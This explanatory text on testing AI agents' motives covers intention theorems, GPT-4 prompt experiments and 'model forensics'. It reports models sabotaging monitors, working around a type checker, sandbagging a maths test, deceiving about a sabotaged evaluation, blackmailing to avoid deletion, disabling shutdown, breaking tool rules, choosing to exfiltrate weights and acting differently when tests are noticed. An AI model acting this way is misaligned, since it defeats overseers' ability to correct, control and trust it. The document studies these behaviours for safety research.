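Experiments can reveal much more about what an agent has learned. Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorem about causal models applies to agents that adapt to a wide enough range of changes in their environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result by changing the agent's goals rather than its environment. This result applies to agents that take a goal as input and nearly always do almost as well as possible, even when the goal has many steps.

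The researchers find out what such an agent has learned by offering it choices between incompatible goals. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a simple version in *World Models in Pieces*. Suppose a robot on a slippery tile has a 0.3 probability of moving forward when it tries to. The experimenter offers it a choice between moving forward exactly r times in ten tries and exactly r + 1 times, and the robot signals its choice with its first action. A perfect agent chooses the larger number when r is 0, 1 or 2, but the smaller one when r is 3, because three successes are more likely than four. The experimenter then estimates the probability as (3 + 0.5)/11, or about 0.32.

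Richens and colleagues prove that the error in their own estimate of a probability p is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the largest number of steps in a goal that the agent can handle, and δ is its maximum failure rate compared with a perfect agent. If p is 0.3, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.068. The method doesn't need access to the agent's internals. In experiments with 20 states and five actions, it worked well even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

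Inferring an environment's transition probabilities from an agent's policy doesn't work if the agent can plan only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be perfect at one-step goals without its policy revealing anything about those probabilities.

The guarantee test also requires knowing which parts of the next state cause which others. The recovered model gives the probability of each next state, but it may not include this causal information. On the locked route, the robot's goal, vase and points all change together, so an agent can pursue many goals there without learning whether the points depend on the vase. Richens and colleagues explain that an agent needs this causal knowledge to adapt to changes in the environment, but not to adapt to new goals.

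Lu and colleagues argue that it is unrealistic to expect an agent to do well at every goal. They prove that if an imperfect agent's choices depend only on its goal and current state, no limit on its failure rate can hold for goals of every length. They also show that if an agent does badly at a set of goals, the same behaviour would count as competent in an imaginary world where at least one action has different effects. An observer with only the policy therefore can't tell whether the agent has a false picture of the world or a correct one that it uses badly.

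One solution is to test one action and result at a time, and trust the recovered model only where the agent passes. In an example with goals of 100 steps, this guarantees an error of at most 0.67%, compared with 5.31% under the earlier theorem. In a maze with 625 positions, the agent performed almost perfectly on tasks that depended on parts of the maze where it had passed, but often got stuck in loops on tasks that depended on parts where it had failed.

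To decide whether the agent passes, the experimenter must know the true probability or have a good estimate of it. The method can therefore confirm that an agent's beliefs about the world are accurate, but it cannot identify a false belief. Intentions often depend on false beliefs, as when Louis ran over his uncle without knowing who the man was.

None of these theorems shows that an agent uses its world model to choose. A robot could be controlled by a table that lists the best first move for every goal and situation. If the table is accurate, the experimenter can work out from it the probability of slipping on each tile, but the robot only looks up its next move and never uses those probabilities. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. A robot's policy could likewise encode the fact that the short route breaks the vase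 without that fact affecting its choice.

### The evidence each version of the test requires

The versions of the intention test differ in how much they require an analyst to know.

| Version | Passive observation | Interventions | Internal access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural intention, frozen policy | enough only if guarantees occur naturally and the analyst can adjust for other causes | otherwise necessary, with learning switched off | unnecessary |
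| Behavioural intention, retrained policy | not enough | necessary during training | unnecessary |
| Subjective intention | not enough | enough if the agent is robustly optimal and follows the tie rule | otherwise necessary, to find its utility function and causal model |

Like subjective intention, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test requires knowledge of the agent's own probabilities and utilities. An analyst can assume these, but the verdict is then only as reliable as the assumptions.

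Internal access could settle the poker case. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for the player. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 0.5. The other estimates it from her opponent's behaviour and calls if it is below 0.5. Anyone who could read the program would know what she wanted, provided that the variable labelled as her chance of winning did represent it. A neural network has no such labels, so an analyst would have to intervene on its internal activity, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban agent's plans.

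## Testing the motives of language model agents

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then use methods that include reinforcement learning to make it follow instructions and act as an agent, for example by writing code or sending emails. Such a model is in one respect easier to test than the vase robots, which would have to learn what a lamp means before an experimenter could use it to tell them that an outcome will happen anyway. An experimenter can tell a language model this in its prompt, but the same sentence may also change the model's other beliefs.

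### The GPT-4 demonstrations

Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4's motives by giving it a scenario and then adding a sentence that fixed an outcome. If the meaning of its reply changed, they counted that as a change of policy. They argued that GPT-4 can be treated as an agent because it adapts to what it reads, and does so fairly reliably across many tasks. Their theorem linking changes in behaviour to an agent's reasons should therefore hold approximately.

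In the first scenario, a user thinks they are having a heart attack and asks whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call the emergency number and not to treat themselves. When the researchers added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended a regular-strength aspirin for anyone not allergic to it. Under the behavioural definition, an outcome is intended if guaranteeing it changes what the agent does. By this definition, GPT-4 intended to get the user to seek medical help.

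In the second scenario, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit and invited the user to guess. It agreed if the user's first message already suggested a banana, but still gave hints if the user suggested an apple. The apple case is a useful control because it shows that GPT-4 did not drop its plan whenever the user named a fruit.

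In a harder version, the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 wrote that it needed to get "monkey" first, hinted at a fruit that monkeys like, and moved on to "banana" once the user had said it. Ward and colleagues infer that GPT-4 intended the user to say "monkey" as a means of getting "banana". But the user said "monkey" in response to GPT-4's hint, so the outcome resulted from GPT-4's plan and was not guaranteed in advance. A test with a guaranteed outcome would have the user mention monkeys in the first message.

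The test went wrong in the last scenario. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Guaranteeing the user's knowledge changed GPT-4's behaviour, so a literal reading of the definition implies that it translated the text in order to teach the user to make C-4.

Ward and colleagues give two interpretations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. It would then not have intended the result, like Louis, who did not know that he had run over his uncle. Or it may have recognised the instructions from the start, and the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case, it may have intended to teach the user.

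A third prompt could test whether the guarantee mattered. In it, the user would say that the text was about C-4 and that they knew nothing about making it. If GPT-4 refused that request too, the likely cause of both refusals would be the name of the explosive, not what the user knew. A refusal is also an odd response from a model that intended to teach, because translating the text for a user who already knew how to make C-4 would have been pointless but no more harmful.

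These demonstrations consist of individual replies. A language model's output is partly random, and a small change in the prompt's wording can alter the answer, so later researchers ran each version of a prompt many times and compared how often each answer occurred.

### Model forensics

*Why Did My Model Do That?* (Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, 2026) applies such experiments to models that have done something suspicious. In one hypothetical case, a company catches its coding agent putting a bug in the code that monitors the agent. A filter that holds back destructive commands until a user approves them may be enough if the agent was confused, but an agent trying to escape monitoring would look for a way around the filter. The researchers first called this work "model incrimination" and later "model forensics", a more neutral name for an inquiry that may also clear the model.

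They count a harmful action as misaligned if the model knew it went against the user's wishes, and as a mistake if the model did not realise it was causing harm. This distinction differs from the one between intended and incidental effects. Robot D would rather not break the vase but breaks it on the way to its goal. If D knew its owner wanted the vase intact, its action would be misaligned, although the breakage would still be incidental. An investigator therefore has to find out both what the model was trying to achieve and whether it knew the user would object.

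The group's paper, *Model Incrimination*, uses six environments in which models acting as agents behave suspiciously. The investigation has two steps:

1. Read the chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes before it acts, and list possible explanations.
2. Change the prompt or the environment to test what each explanation predicts.

Nobody knows the model's true reasons, so the researchers look for agreement between experiments with different weaknesses. They also advise against prompts that nudge the model towards the bad action and against impossible tasks, because a model's bad choice reveals little about its motives when it had no acceptable option.

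In one environment, DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on a maths test, often because it took a document about the consequences of scoring too well as an instruction to underperform. In another, it deceived people about a sabotaged evaluation to stay consistent with its own earlier behaviour, which the researchers had made up. *Model Incrimination* also reports that the strongest models were strategic about reward hacking (cheating for a high score), while weaker models were not.

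### A shortcut past the type errors

The most detailed test of a motive concerns Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The researchers asked it to make a small improvement to a software library. It had to set up a type checker, a program that looks for errors such as adding a number to a piece of text, and make the checker run before every commit (a saved change to the code). Then it had to add a marker file and commit it. The library already contained many type errors, so the checker blocked the commit. Kimi could either fix all the errors or break its instructions by working around the check. It worked around the check in 13% of runs.

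Its written reasoning suggested laziness. It often remarked that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, and it sometimes claimed that its own approach was more proper than the user's. The researchers tested two explanations:

- **Kimi was avoiding work.** If so, it should take fewer shortcuts when there are fewer errors to fix. The workaround rate fell smoothly as the researchers reduced the number of errors.
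- **Kimi thought it was not supposed to fix the errors.** If so, it should sometimes recommend leaving them when asked about the situation in the third person. It never did.

The first experiment resembles a guarantee, because reducing the number of errors spares Kimi some of the work a shortcut would avoid, whichever option it chooses. With no errors there is nothing to work around, so the informative result is the gradual decline in shortcuts as errors are removed. But a model that tried to fix everything, got stuck and gave up might show the same decline. To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter could compare many easy errors with a few hard ones. A lazy model should take more shortcuts when the errors are many and easy, while a model that gets stuck should take more when they are few and hard.

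The researchers then tested whether Kimi knew that the user would object. They let it choose between a narrow review of its work, which would miss the workaround, and a broad one, which would find it. If Kimi wanted to hide the workaround, it should have chosen the narrow review more often after taking a workaround than after fixing all the errors, but it did not.

They conclude that the laziness was real, but found no substantial evidence that Kimi was knowingly defying the user. They do not treat this as proof of innocence. Kimi may have recognised the test, misunderstood the choice of reviews, or known that it was cheating but been unwilling to cover it up. One way to check the test would be to instruct Kimi to hide a workaround and see whether it then picks the narrow review. If it doesn't, its choices in the original experiment are weak evidence about its motives.

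A behaviour this rare also takes many runs to study. Distinguishing a rate of 13% from a rate half as high requires about 330 runs of each version, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting the difference.

In another environment, Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would make an older model, GPT-3.5, better at maths in general. It often wrote the answers to the practice problems into the prompt instead. When the researchers made it state after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this, it stopped. They attribute the original behaviour to poor judgement. This is plausible, but a model that was knowingly cheating might also have stopped because the requirement alerted it that someone was checking.

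### Why Kimi K2.5 warned the investors

Singh and colleagues also investigated a case of whistleblowing. The model had to improve an email asking investors to fund a company based in Myanmar. A legal review among the company's documents showed that the company's main client used its product to surveil and target whole populations. Kimi K2.5 often added a warning to the email, but DeepSeek v3.2 never did.

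| What the researchers changed | How often Kimi K2.5 gave a warning |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Legal review replaced with harmless content | 0% |
| Ethical content removed | 35% |
| Several main factors removed together | about 3% |
| Email addressed to the company's board | 88% |
| Email addressed to a reporter | 29% |
| Email addressed to a regulator | 23% |
| Email addressed to landlords | 11% |

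Removing the legal concerns, the risks or the need to protect investors lowered the warning rate by around 10 percentage points in each case. Removing the ethical content had about three times that effect, and removing the need to protect the company had almost none. Whichever motive the researchers removed, Kimi still gave a warning in at least 35% of runs. Like robot C, which would take the short route for either the goal or the broken vase, Kimi seems to have had more reasons to act than it needed.

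Some influences appeared only when others were absent. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself, but it lowered the rate once the researchers removed several other factors. An investigator who tested one factor at a time would have concluded that the country was irrelevant. The minimal sets in the formal definitions address this problem, but testing every combination of factors soon becomes impractical.

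The choice of recipient complicates the ethical explanation. If exposing wrongdoing were the model's only motive, it should have been at least as likely to tell a regulator or a reporter as to tell an investor. Singh and colleagues conclude that the recipient's financial stake in the company also mattered.

Kimi's own explanations were of limited help because they endorsed many motives at once. Ethics was not the motive it mentioned most often, even though removing the ethical content lowered the rate more than removing any other motive. The experiment is also ambiguous. A client's abuses put investors' money and reputations at risk, so deleting the ethical content may also have removed part of the financial reason for a warning.

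These edits removed possible motives instead of guaranteeing outcomes. To guarantee an outcome, the prompt could say that the investors had already read the legal review. If Kimi then left the warning out, informing them would have been one of its reasons for including it. If Kimi still included the warning, some other reason would have been enough, such as refusing to take part in a misleading pitch.

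### Blackmail and shutdown

Follow-up experiments made several alarming results look less sinister. Anthropic had reported that leading models took harmful actions in simulated scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. Blackmail by a model that faces deletion suggests that it acted to preserve itself.

Hopman and colleagues found that much of this behaviour depended on an instruction in the prompt for the model to analyse its situation and "what that situation implies for your ability to continue pursuing your goals". When they removed it, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%. Macar and colleagues examined the model's reasoning and found that sentences about self-preservation had a negligible effect on the blackmail rate.

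The fall to 18% is good evidence that results from the original prompt overstated how readily the model would resort to blackmail, but it is weaker evidence about the motive. The instruction may have given the model a reason to protect itself or drawn its attention to one it already had, and neither possibility explains the remaining 18%. A guarantee would also help here. If the model learned that the company had permanently cancelled the deletion and still sent the threat, it would not have needed survival as a reason to send it. The 86% figure comes from an older model, and Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing such behaviour in the original tests.

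Rajamanoharan and Nanda studied models that, while solving maths problems, disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. This too looked like self-preservation, but the researchers found that it was unclear to the models whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When the prompt made clear that the shutdown instruction had priority, the resistance disappeared.

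In that setting, the models had no drive to stay on strong enough to override a clear instruction. But if they resisted in order to finish the maths, staying on was still an intended outcome, because it was a means to finishing. The coffee robot resists being switched off for the same reason. The follow-up weakens the claim that the models valued survival for its own sake, but not the claim that an agent may resist shutdown to complete a task.

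To test the second claim directly, the experimenter could leave the conflicting instructions in place and add that another system would solve any remaining problems. The model would then have no reason to prevent the shutdown if its only aim were to get the problems solved, but it would still have one if it aimed to keep running.

Confusion and over-caution explain other cases. Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results when testers gave it results containing fake defamatory content about Anthropic. Anthropic found that the model had mistaken the content for a prompt injection, which is text planted to hijack a model, and had learned in training to ignore such text. Gemini 3 Pro was explicitly told to use only one tool, but broke that rule when the tool was corrupted. It stopped doing so once its instructions covered what to do if the tool failed.

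Researchers in model forensics collected cases like these to show that a bad action does not prove a bad motive. The cases establish this, but because the researchers chose them to illustrate the point, we cannot use them to estimate how often suspicious behaviour is harmless.

### CHIVE

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this kind of experiment. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), came out of Anthropic and its fellows programme in August 2026. It works in four steps:

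1. Run a model on many prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. Have a second model read the responses and pick out unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time.
3. Have an investigator agent edit the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collect new responses and measure how the rate changes.
4. Have a judge score how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

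One investigator asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to but not including "max", then adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated this range in 26 of 30 responses, usually giving it as 2 to 9. After the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma misstated the range in only 1 of 30. The error remained when the investigator removed all the surrounding code, which ruled out that code as the explanation.

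The parameter names caused the error, but they were not Gemma's reason for making it. CHIVE finds features of a prompt that influence a model, whether or not they relate to the model's goals. Its experiments provide evidence about motives only when the edit changes something the model could be trying to achieve.

A full investigation costs about $1 to $2 in fees for the investigating model. Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured effects of the edits rather than the written explanations, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They use these effects to test whether other methods can predict what a model would do.

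For each investigation, the researchers wrote up to four claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed the rate by 15 points or less. For Gemma, 1,408 investigations produced 4,433 claims. The researchers dropped claims with vague explanations, balanced true and false ones, and then dropped those whose effects they could not reproduce or whose edits changed several things at once. This left 1,294 claims.

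An AI predictor then read each conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also use one of three tools that read Gemma's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. An activation oracle answers questions about the activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them into labelled features. The scores in the table give the probability that a predictor rated a random true claim as more likely to be true than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

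| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two tools made Gemini's much worse. The result was the same when the researchers studied the model Qwen3-8B instead, allowed more tool use, or restored the claims they had dropped.

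The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder stated the connection for 3 of 479 true claims. It also sometimes misled the predictor. In one case, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc" although the user had not named a channel. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default ended the behaviour. The autoencoder's output mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that the default didn't matter.

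This affects how much weight safety reports deserve. In a post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues discuss statements in Anthropic's reports on its own models, such as the claim that a model that bypassed permissions saw this as legitimate. That claim is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions had it thought doing so was illegitimate. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive evidence and testing them with experiments where possible.

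They also give three reasons why the result may not apply to every use of the tools. First, most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple mistakes or odd choices in stories. Safety reports deal with more sophisticated conduct, such as writing code to fool a grader, and this may leave clearer traces. Second, the same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests where researchers trained a hidden quirk into a model. Third, the predictors could only read activations, not change them, because changing activations would have come close to running the experiment itself.

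### Stated reasons and measured causes

CHIVE also found stated reasons that did not match the measured causes. Qwen3-8B was asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses when the show came first in the list, but in only 4 of 30 when it came last. In its reasoning, the model mentioned that the show had been a big hit, but not its place in the list. The show's fame may have played some part, but its place in the list mattered more.

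A model's reasoning can also leave out an influence on its answer altogether. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, asked two models to judge whether the writer of a story about an ethical dilemma was in the wrong. In some prompts, the user suggested that the writer was in the wrong. This lowered a DeepSeek model's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5% and a small Gemma model's from 76.2% to 72.6%. The researchers searched 500 responses from each model and found that 113 of the DeepSeek model's responses acknowledged the suggestion, compared with only 4 of the Gemma model's.

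Im and colleagues traced the suggestion's influence by keeping a response fixed and comparing the model's likely next words with and without the suggestion. Much of the effect passed through activations at the question and at spaces, line breaks and punctuation. When they replaced the activations at those points with those from the other version of the prompt, the model's likely wording moved towards that version's. In one example, removing the suggestion's influence made Gemma more likely to say that the author felt "guilt" at an apology and less likely to say "suspicious". This method works where reading alone may fail because it changes the activations and measures the result.

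Without special training, models are also unreliable when asked what would have changed their answers. Karvonen and colleagues gave models posts in which a user stated an opinion about who was at fault, then asked whether removing that opinion would change the model's verdict. Qwen3-8B answered yes every time, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B never did. After training on CHIVE's results, Qwen3-8B answered yes in 82% of cases where the opinion had made a difference and 9% of those where it had not.

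The improvement does not seem to come from introspection, because a different model trained on the same facts about Qwen3-8B predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour just as well. Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors, but they were specific, confident and often wrong, which misled strong predictors.

Singh and colleagues still start by reading the chain of thought. Even if it omits or misstates the causes of the model's actions, it shows how the model interpreted its situation, which an investigator might not guess. Without it, few people would have thought to test whether DeepSeek R1 had read a warning about high scores as an instruction. Future models may reason less openly, and investigators would then need another source of hypotheses.

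### Objections to testing by edits

The C-4 case illustrates the most common objection, that one edit can change several things. An edit can also fail to remove everything it was meant to remove. CHIVE deals with this partly by describing each edit by its purpose, such as "change the athlete to a musician", and then making the edit again in a different way. About 90% of the claims passed this check, and about 90% of the remaining claims passed a check for edits that changed more than one thing.

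Changing only one fact in a prompt and checking that a different wording gives the same result are not enough to establish a model's motives. A prompt that says "you will not be deleted" can pass both checks, but either wording also tells the model that someone thinks deletion is relevant. Singh and colleagues recommend combining methods with different weaknesses and looking for agreement. They also advise reading little into a failed prediction unless there is good reason to think the experiment would have worked if the hypothesis were true.

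A model may also recognise that it is in a test. In the whistleblowing study, Kimi K2.5 wrote in fewer than 10% of runs that the situation looked like a simulation. It gave warnings at almost the same rate in those runs as in the others, but the researchers still excluded them from the analysis. They think Kimi was only noticing that the situation was artificial, not working out what the test measured and changing its behaviour to suit. Their comparison depends on what Kimi wrote, so it could not detect suspicions that Kimi did not write down.

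Recognising a test can make a model behave worse as well as better. Lindner and colleagues found that Gemini models sometimes realised that a test was designed to detect a particular bad action and then deliberately took that action. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often treated such tests as puzzles that called for an unconventional solution, or as simulations without consequences in which it should play along. A test can therefore overstate or understate how badly a model would behave in a real situation.

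The most fundamental objection is that a model may have no stable motive to find. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) describes a scenario in which an agent could send a company's secret model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, to an unauthorised outsider. The facts of the scenario stayed the same, but the model's choice changed with how it had to respond. When it had to choose between performing the action and refusing, it almost always refused. It chose the harmful action in all ten responses when it had to state its next action in words, and in all ten when it had to act by using a tool.

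Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, has suggested that one part of a network might drive an action while another part represents disapproval of it, and that a model might hold a belief at one point in a text but not at another. If so, it may be a mistake to look for a single reason for an action, as one would with a person.

Researchers in model forensics use "motive" to mean a simple factor that helps explain what a model does in many situations, so their work does not require models to have human-like motives. On this view, laziness is a good explanation of Kimi K2 Thinking's shortcuts if it also predicts what Kimi will do in other tedious tasks. An explanation that holds only for one format or one prompt hardly counts as a motive.

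That reply makes the objection testable. Ward and colleagues' definition already allows an agent to intend an outcome in some settings but not in others, and those settings can differ in answer format. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, often cheated at puzzles, and instructions did little to prevent it, but it mostly stopped when its opponent was a human. Experimenters should use tools to test an agent that will work with tools, since a multiple-choice question about the stolen weights would have given the wrong answer.
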